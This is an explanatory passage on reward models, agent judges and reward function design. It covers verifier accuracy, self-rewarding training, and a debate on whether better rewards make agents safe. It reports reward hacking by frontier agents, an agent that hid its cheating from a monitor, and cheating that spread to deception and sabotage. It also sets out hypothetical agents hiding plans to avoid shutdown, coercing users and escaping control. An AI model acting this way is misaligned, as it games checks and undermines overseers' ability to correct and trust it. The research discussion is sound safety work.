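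Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. They had started from a different language model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise engineers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own starting model.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. The rank correlation between its scores and later performance was 0.26 for picking the best response and 0.37 for PPO. Personalised versions of two other benchmarks did worse, at 0.03 to 0.14. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, Personalized RewardBench scored above 0.9 for both uses, so it may still help engineers find a good reward model even though it ranks the full set poorly.

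### Writing the criteria first

A generative reward model writes out its judgment in words and ends with a score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one at DeepSeek in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. It writes principles that suit the request, then critiques each response and gives each a score from 1 to 10. In the last stage of training, the model received a reward of 1 when it gave the best response the highest score and −1 when it didn't.

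The principles vary between attempts, so the model can judge the same responses many times and add up the scores. With 32 judgments, a response's total can range from 32 to 320, which separates responses that would tie on a scale of 1 to 10. Average accuracy on four sets of tests rose from 67.9% with one judgment to 71.0% with 32, and to 72.8% when a second model discarded the worse half of the judgments.

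Writing principles improves a reward model's accuracy only if the principles are good. GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult chat questions was 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with principles it had written itself, and 77.8% with principles that had already led to a correct verdict. The last result is partly circular because the researchers used the correct answers to select those principles. DeepSeek's model learned to write useful principles, and its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5% without them.

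For the ticket, such a model might well generate the criteria "the fare must be refundable" and "the booking must be complete". If it is given only the closing message, it will apply these sensible criteria to a false claim. Liu and colleagues did not use their model to train other models, leaving that to future work.

### Rubrics, steps and outcomes

A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe how they built Microsoft's Universal Verifier, one of the more careful judges, and what went wrong.

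When writing rubrics, language models often add requirements that the user never stated. A rubric for the ticket might give points for comparing three airlines, and so penalise an agent that found the right fare on the first site. Criteria can also overlap, so an agent that picks the wrong date may lose points for the date, the price and the booking. A model that writes the rubric after seeing the trajectory tends to tailor the criteria to what the agent did, so the Universal Verifier writes the rubric from the task alone. Some criteria apply only under certain conditions, such as when no refundable fare exists, and the verifier drops those whose conditions aren't met.

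The verifier gives a process score and an outcome verdict. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned, and it doesn't penalise the agent for obstacles outside its control. The outcome verdict is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. For example, a rubric might give 2 points for finding the flights, 4 for choosing the right fare and 4 for completing the booking. An unrequested purchase would add a 2-point criterion on which the agent earns nothing, so the process score could be at most 10 out of 12.

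| What the agent did | Share of checks passed | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked the right ticket | 1 | 1 | Success |
| Booked a non-refundable ticket | 0.8 | 0.6 | Failure |
| Left the right ticket in the basket | 0 | 0.6 | Failure |
| Booked the right ticket and insurance | 1 | 0.83 | Failure |
| Stopped at a login page | 0 | 1 | Failure |

If an agent were trained only on the outcome, it would get the same reward for being blocked by a login page as for wasting the user's money. With only the process score, stopping at the login page would get the same reward as booking a ticket, so the rubric has to penalise giving up too early. The Universal Verifier's guidelines do this.

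The same trade-off arises when a judge scores every step. If an agent picks the wrong fare at step 12 of 40, a final score of 0 discourages all 40 actions, including the good ones. Scoring each step can identify the mistake, but it also gives the judge 40 chances to be wrong and, like a robot's progress score, can reward the agent for not finishing.

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on 246 human-labelled trajectories. On the 140 that the team used while developing the verifier, it accepted 1% of failed runs, while WebVoyager accepted 45% and WebJudge 22%. On the other 106, which are a fairer test, the verifier accepted 8%, WebVoyager 60% and WebJudge 40%. The verifier also rejected nearly a third of the successful runs in each set, which the paper's summary doesn't mention. With the same newer language model as the verifier, WebVoyager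 accepted only 10% of failed runs in the first set, but it rejected 44% of successful ones.

When the people who labelled the 106 trajectories saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome labels, nearly always from success to failure. The verifier had probably found mistakes they had missed, though some labellers may have deferred to it.

### How often judges believe the agent

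*AgentRewardBench* also tested 12 judges based on language models. When the best, using GPT-4o, reported a success, it was right 69.8% of the time. In one of its errors, the user had asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. Judges were much worse at noticing side effects. When a judge using GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time, so it would be little help with the unwanted insurance.

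The experts' labels are uncertain too. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 of the runs that the experts had marked as successful and counted eight as failures under their own stricter guidelines.

The most thorough test so far is *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026), which collected 1,019 trajectories of agents using websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each trajectory, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Of the 27 judges tested, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both at 89.5%.

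Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1% of the successful runs and 11.1% of the failed ones. Because 43% of the runs were successful, about 86% of those it accepted were successes. This looks like a clear improvement on 2025, although the tasks are different. But the 86% figure depends on how often the agent succeeds. If an agent succeeds only 10% of the time, as it might early in training, the same error rates would mean that slightly more than half of the accepted runs were failures.

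Accuracy fell sharply on 284 difficult runs, most of which the human labellers had disagreed about. Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, no better than rejecting every run, because 70% of these runs were failures. The average judge scored 52%. Some small open models accepted almost every failure. Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, caught only 1.5% of them.

All 27 judges erred mainly by accepting tasks that the agent had not finished. Sun and colleagues traced this to the agent's own text. Changing which screenshots the judges saw moved accuracy by less than half a point, but removing the agent's written reasoning and actions lowered it by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Judges that rely this heavily on the agent's account are easy to mislead, and training an agent against them could teach it to write more convincing accounts.

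Combining judges helped little because they tended to fail on the same runs. A majority vote of the top three was only about a point better than the best judge alone.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on nearly 100,000 judgments on which several strong judges had agreed. Fine-tuning raised the share of difficult failures the model caught from 14.1% to 57.6%, but lowered the share of difficult successes it accepted from 97.7% to 66.3%. The roughly 51,200 judgments needed for a modest training run would cost about $4,000 with Opus 4.8 and $68 with the fine-tuned model. These results come from recorded trajectories, so they don't show whether an agent trained on the model's verdicts would book more tickets correctly or learn to fail in ways the model still misses.

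A judge could also look for evidence itself. The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) can act in the agent's environment when the recording isn't enough, and *VeriCUA* (2026) also treats verification as a task for an agent. In the ticket example, such a judge could open the page that lists the user's bookings. This is the most direct way to catch false claims, but the environment must still be running, and the judge must avoid changing anything.

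*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a judge only to choose between finished attempts. It compares the attempts in pairs, on tasks that include programming and robotics, and submits the winner. As with robots, this is safer than training on the judge's scores, but it suits only tasks where the rejected attempts can be discarded, which excludes tasks like buying a ticket.

### Rewards a model gives itself

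Some researchers have tried to replace the judge with an intrinsic reward computed from the model's own answers. With majority voting, the model answers the same question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one receives a reward of 1.

Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and two wrong answers 30% of the time each. On the other 40, it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, another 30%, and the right one 30%. Its accuracy is 36%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 60%, although it has learned nothing new about any question. More of this training can't raise accuracy further, and the model now always fails the 40 questions it used to get right 30% of the time.

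Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used majority voting as the reward and more than doubled a mathematical model's accuracy on a competition without giving it any correct answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that such training at first kept up with training on correct answers, but that accuracy could then collapse. The model had learned to give the same answer to every question, so its answer always matched the majority and earned the reward.

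Self-certainty rewards a model for being confident in each word. It is the average KL divergence D(U‖p), where p is the model's probability distribution over the next word and U gives every word the same probability. If there were only four possible words, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% would give a reward of 0.62 bits, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would give 2.99 bits. The reward is the same whether the likely word is right or wrong, so an agent that is confidently mistaken about the refund rules still gets a high reward.

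Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that rewarding self-certainty worked about as well as rewarding correct answers for training on mathematics. But when they used a fixed copy of the starting model to measure self-certainty, the policy learned to raise its score by adding an easy, already solved problem to the end of its answer.

The reward may explain less of the early gains than it seems to. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one of the Qwen models that many of these studies use. Its accuracy on a mathematics test rose by about 29 points when the reward was based on correct answers, 27 when it was based on majority voting and 21 when it was random. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Training apparently brought out habits that the Qwen model already had. A self-generated reward therefore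 needs testing on several kinds of model and against a random reward.

By contrast, novelty bonuses encourage varied answers. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) gave the model a count-based bonus for final answers it had rarely produced. Counting final answers avoids rewarding changes in wording alone. They found that the bonus improved accuracy and kept the model from settling on too few answers.

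The weight on the intrinsic reward matters, as it did with the earlier exploration bonuses, because an agent can always produce new wrong answers. Yu and colleagues describe a total reward of λ times the intrinsic reward plus 1 − λ times the task reward. With that formula, an invented fare with a full bonus of 1 earns more than a familiar correct one whenever λ is above 0.5.

### Reward hacking by frontier agents

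Verifiable rewards don't prevent reward hacking, because an agent that can write code may be able to satisfy or alter the check without doing the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on one set of software tasks and in 30.4% on a smaller set of research-engineering tasks. METR suggested that the rate was higher on the second set partly because agents could see the scoring code.

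OpenAI found similar cheating while training a model to write code. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) report in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that a second model detected more of the cheating when it read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions. When the second model's verdict was made part of the reward, the agent under heavy training kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, so here too the text being judged became less reliable.

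Anthropic's 2025 report, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more willing to deceive and to sabotage work in unrelated tests. The researchers had given the model information about ways to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks prevented most of this broader misbehavior, though the model continued to cheat.

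## Whether a better reward function would make an agent safe

An engineer who finds a loophole in a coding agent's tests can close it. Some researchers argue that repairs like this won't be enough to make much more capable agents safe. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers will train capable agents on broad rewards, such as a company's profit or a user's health.
2. Nobody knows how to write a broad reward that goes only to behaviour people want.
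3. Strong optimisation finds the unwanted behaviour that earns reward.
4. Even with a correct reward, a trained agent may pursue something else.

If a robot arm opens the wrong drawer because the reward model gives that a high score, the reward itself is wrong. Researchers call this *outer misalignment*, and a better reward function would fix it. If the arm is correctly rewarded for opening the middle drawer but learns to pull brass handles, because that drawer always had one in training, the agent has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. This is *inner misalignment*, or goal misgeneralisation, and a better reward function would not necessarily fix it.

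### Will developers need broad rewards?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They argue that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people know, and that the human data that could still improve strong models is running out. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round (*Era of Experience*, 2026).

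AlphaProof also supports the opposite view, that imitation and checkable tasks may be enough. Its reward was very narrow, since it came from a program that verifies proofs.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, thinks developers will want more than this. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he points out that people can found and run companies while language models can't, and that an AI that could would be very valuable. He also notes that a person learns to drive with little instruction, while teaching an AI took 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters replied that the person also benefits from evolution, years of everyday experience and roads designed for human drivers. Byrnes answered that he wasn't crediting people's reward functions for the difference, so the comparison provides little evidence about which rewards developers will need.

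This premise is a forecast, so no experiment can settle it. It is probably at least partly true, because no program can check whether a five-year business plan was good until the five years are over.

### A reward that users can correct

Silver and Sutton also propose a broad reward. They criticise what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action without seeing its results, because the agent then can't discover anything the expert doesn't appreciate. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure what actually happened. For a cooking assistant, the reward would come from someone who ate the cake and reported how it tasted, instead of from an expert who rated the recipe.

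A single measurement rarely captures what a user wants, so a neural network would combine several. For a user who wants to get fitter, these might be heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network so that a higher output meant a more satisfied user. The agent would try to increase this output as the network changed.

In a simple version, the reward could be w₁ times the hours of sleep plus w₂ times the number of steps in thousands. If both weights are 1, a daily plan with 8 hours of sleep and 8,000 steps earns 16, while one with 5 hours and 20,000 steps earns 25. The agent chooses the second plan, and the user is soon exhausted. If the user's complaints raise w₁ to 5, the plans earn 48 and 45, and the agent switches to the first.

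A reward that can change in response to people's concerns doesn't have to be right at the start. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody can write a safe broad reward in advance. Silver and Sutton argue that if an AI began using up the Earth's resources to make paperclips, as in the well-known thought experiment, people would show concern long before the resources ran out, and the reward would change. But they acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

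### Byrnes's criticism

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably rely on reinforcement learning, but expects this proposal to fail. If the fitness reward counts steps recorded by a tracker, for example, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the shaker produces 8,000 steps a day and the user sleeps for 8 hours, the agent still earns 48, and no choice of weights can make a real walk of 8,000 steps score higher.

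Adding heart rate to the reward function would reveal the use of the paint shaker, but the agent could instead force the user to exercise. If the reward also depends on the user's satisfaction, the agent could threaten the user into reporting that they are satisfied. An agent with five years to help someone learn Spanish might steal money to hire tutors, or bribe the examiner.

Byrnes pictures the network as setting weights for 100 such measurements, and calls this "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every possible combination is dangerous, user feedback can only replace one dangerous reward with another. He says the paper is vague and that he may have misread the design. His examples show that a safe combination is hard to write, but they don't prove that none exists.

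The main disagreement is about whether people can correct the reward in time. Byrnes accepts that trial and error works today. When an agent in a boat-racing game scored points by spinning in circles while on fire, its designers could change the reward or the course. He expects trial and error to fail once an agent can predict that its developers will switch it off or retrain it if they see what it is doing. The agent would then have a reason to hide its plans, because continuing to run is useful for almost any goal.

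Silver and Sutton point out that drug trials and other physical experiments take time, which may slow how fast AI improves itself. That would give people longer to notice problems, but it wouldn't reveal any that an agent was hiding. A shorter planning horizon might help more. An agent rewarded only for the user's fitness over the next hour has little reason to seize control of anything, but it also can't do the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive.

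In experiments, retraining chatbot reward models on new comparisons reduced overoptimisation, which supports correcting rewards while they are in use. But when OpenAI penalised a coding agent for cheating that a monitor could detect, the agent kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Byrnes's prediction that correction will eventually fail catastrophically goes far beyond either result and rests mainly on argument.

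### Optimisation pressure

The premise that strong optimisation finds gaps in a reward has the most direct experimental support, from chatbots and robot arms trained on imperfect reward models. A gap matters only if training reaches it, and a KL penalty can keep a policy close to familiar behaviour. But the penalty also keeps the policy away from good strategies that nobody has thought of, which Silver and Sutton hope to find, so developers who want those strategies will have to weaken it. Any estimate of how much damage this would do with far more capable agents is extrapolated from small failures, such as opening the wrong drawer.

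### CoinRun

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) gave their agent a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so running to the end earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

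*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. An agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's 3.63-point advantage could simply mean that it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

Di Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to measure how often their agent hit it by accident. The agent missed the visible coin less often than an agent that ignored it would have, so the coin may have had some influence.

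More varied training helps a lot. Di Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less common as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The 2023 paper describes another remedy, an agent called ACE that kept learning in the new levels without reward. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, ACE went back for the coin.

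Varied training works only if the designer knows what to vary. In CoinRun, the researchers knew that the coin is normally at the end of the level. A real task may contain thousands of such coincidences. Some situations are also too dangerous to include in training, such as a genuine opportunity for the agent to copy itself outside its developers' control.

Byrnes explains that such situations matter for an agent that plans ahead because it compares plans using its learned value function, which may be badly wrong for a new kind of plan. The reward that follows usually corrects this error, and Byrnes accepts that an agent that never stops learning will soon become familiar with most new situations. But the correction comes too late if the plan was to escape or to edit the reward function, and it never comes if the agent avoids the situation.

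His example of avoidance is an addictive drug. Many people refuse to take it because doing so seems like a bad plan, so they never receive the reward that would change their minds. Refusing is good for them, but an agent could likewise avoid the experiences meant to correct it, which would be a problem for a designer relying on reward to shape its goals.

The CoinRun experiments show conclusively that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a highly capable agent would learn a dangerous goal.

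### Do agents aim at reward?

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, is known for the claim that reward is not the optimization target. He means that reward shapes an agent during training but isn't necessarily what the agent tries to get. A basic training rule shows the distinction:

change in θ = αG∇log π(a | s),

where θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, α is a small step size and G is the return. The last factor is the direction of change that makes action *a* more likely in state *s*. If the return was 10, the change is ten times as large as if it was 1, and if it was 0, nothing changes. Nothing in the rule requires the policy to represent the reward or want it. The CoinRun agent can learn from the reward of 10 without ever receiving that number as an input.

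In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner says that the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers led him to waste thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking. These theorems describe agents that are already optimal for some reward, so they don't directly predict what a trained network will do. His rejection of the reward-maximiser idea is a good reply to anyone who thinks a capable agent must try to seize control of its reward signal.

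But an agent that doesn't aim at reward may still aim at something harmful. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes imagines an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button. The agent will probably come to want the button pressed, even if it has no interest in the wire behind the wall that carries the signal. It may then take control of the button from people, although it isn't trying to maximise reward in itself.

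In experiments, the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, the only thing that earned it reward, while the coding agents that tampered with their tests behaved as if they cared more about the score than the task. An engineer therefore can't tell what an agent will aim at just by reading its reward function.

### Reward function design

Byrnes calls for a field of reward function design. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it, yet a tiny change to the reward has enormous effects. If the designers of a superhuman Othello program had swapped the rewards for winning and losing, the program would have become superhuman at losing. Byrnes wants researchers to look for rewards that would make a capable agent care about people's welfare for its own sake.

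He illustrates the difficulty with two rules, "negative reward for lying" and "negative reward for getting caught lying". They are the same rule, even though the first sounds sensible and the second terrible, because the program can penalize only the lies it detects. Suppose a lie gains the agent 1 and the penalty for detection is 30. If the developers catch 5% of lies, lying earns −0.5 on average, so honesty is better. If the agent learns to lie better and they catch only 3%, lying earns 0.1 on average. The penalty can therefore train the agent to hide its lies as well as to be honest.

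In *Reward Function Design*, a companion essay, Byrnes calls rewards like this "behaviorist". The alternative is a reward that depends partly on what the agent is thinking, and he believes human social instincts work this way. People have innate rewards, such as those for eating when hungry and avoiding pain, and most people also come to care about others. Byrnes treats this as proof that some reward function can produce compassion.

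Byrnes argues that if the brain gave a penalty only while a spider was in view, people could end the penalty by closing their eyes, and would learn that unseen spiders don't matter. He suggests that the brain also has a learned detector that responds to the thought of a nearby spider and triggers a real penalty.

A similar detector for other people would explain why the thought of a friend suffering far away is unpleasant. He proposes that this detector learns only when people are physically present. Otherwise, experiences in their absence would gradually train it to stop responding to them.

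The existence proof from human compassion is weaker than it may sound. Byrnes says that the brain's reward function leads to compassion "at least, sometimes". He also says that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning at all, and that his account needs experimental data. An artificial version could also go wrong in new ways, for example by making an AI compassionate towards other AIs but indifferent to people. Values that are safe in a person of ordinary intelligence may change in an agent that can think much further ahead.

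### Curiosity

Byrnes gives curiosity as a rare example of an existing artificial reward that isn't behaviorist. An agent rewarded for information gain may earn a lot the first time it opens a drawer and almost nothing the hundredth time, even if its movements are identical, because its beliefs have changed. So engineers can already build rewards that depend on an agent's internal state.

A compassion reward would be much harder to build than an exploration reward. A program can calculate how much an agent's beliefs have changed, regardless of what they are about. To reward compassion, it would have to find the part of the agent's learned model that represents a person suffering, and keep finding it as the model changed.

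Curiosity also shows that goals can be very different from the rewards that produced them. Byrnes guesses that mathematicians who want to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, are driven by innate rewards for resolving confusion and being admired. Neither reward is specific to mathematics. He includes curiosity among the ideas the new field should study, but a curiosity reward alone gives an agent no reason to care about anyone.

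### Other objections from commenters

One commenter suggested searching for good reward functions automatically, by testing many candidates in simulations with several agents. Byrnes replied that a search helps only if at least one of the candidates is good, and that agents may behave differently outside the simulation.

Another commenter proposed making agents risk-averse and paying them to cooperate. The agent would value a total payment w at 1 − e^(−αw), which can never exceed 1. With α = 1, a certain payment of 5 is worth 0.993, while an even chance of an unlimited payment or nothing is worth at most 0.5. Such an agent would prefer modest, reliable pay to a risky attempt to seize power. The commenter claims that this almost entirely avoids goal misgeneralisation, because it works whatever the agent wants to buy. That seems too optimistic, since the agent still has to learn this attitude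 to risk and apply it to stakes far larger than any in its training.

A broader objection is that the reward is only one part of an agent's design, along with its initial training, its environment and the tools people use to inspect it. On this view, no single number will be safe to optimise hard, however well it is defined. CoinRun supports the first point, because moving the coins during training corrected the agent's behaviour without changing the reward.

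### Language models

Byrnes's argument is mainly about future agents that learn nearly everything by reinforcement learning. Today's language models first learn to predict human text, which makes them behave somewhat like people before they receive any reward. So he accepts a chatbot's apparent kindness as some evidence that it really will behave well. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that the rewards for future agents will be written in code, not natural language.

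One commenter thought the argument applied to language models too. Developers write principles such as Anthropic's constitution, another model interprets them to produce a reward, and reinforcement learning selects among the behaviours that the model being trained has learned from text. General reward models for robots also take instructions in ordinary language, so the contrast between code and language is already less sharp than Byrnes suggests.

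Byrnes replies that putting a learned model inside the reward function changes the form of reward hacking but does not remove it. The drawer experiments support him, since their reward model received a clear instruction in ordinary language.

It is less clear how long a language model's human-like starting point will protect it as developers use more reinforcement learning. Byrnes saw small but growing amounts of ruthless behaviour in models trained this way. In Anthropic's experiment, learning to cheat led to wider misbehaviour, which fits that concern, although Anthropic remedied this by changing what the model was told rather than its reward.
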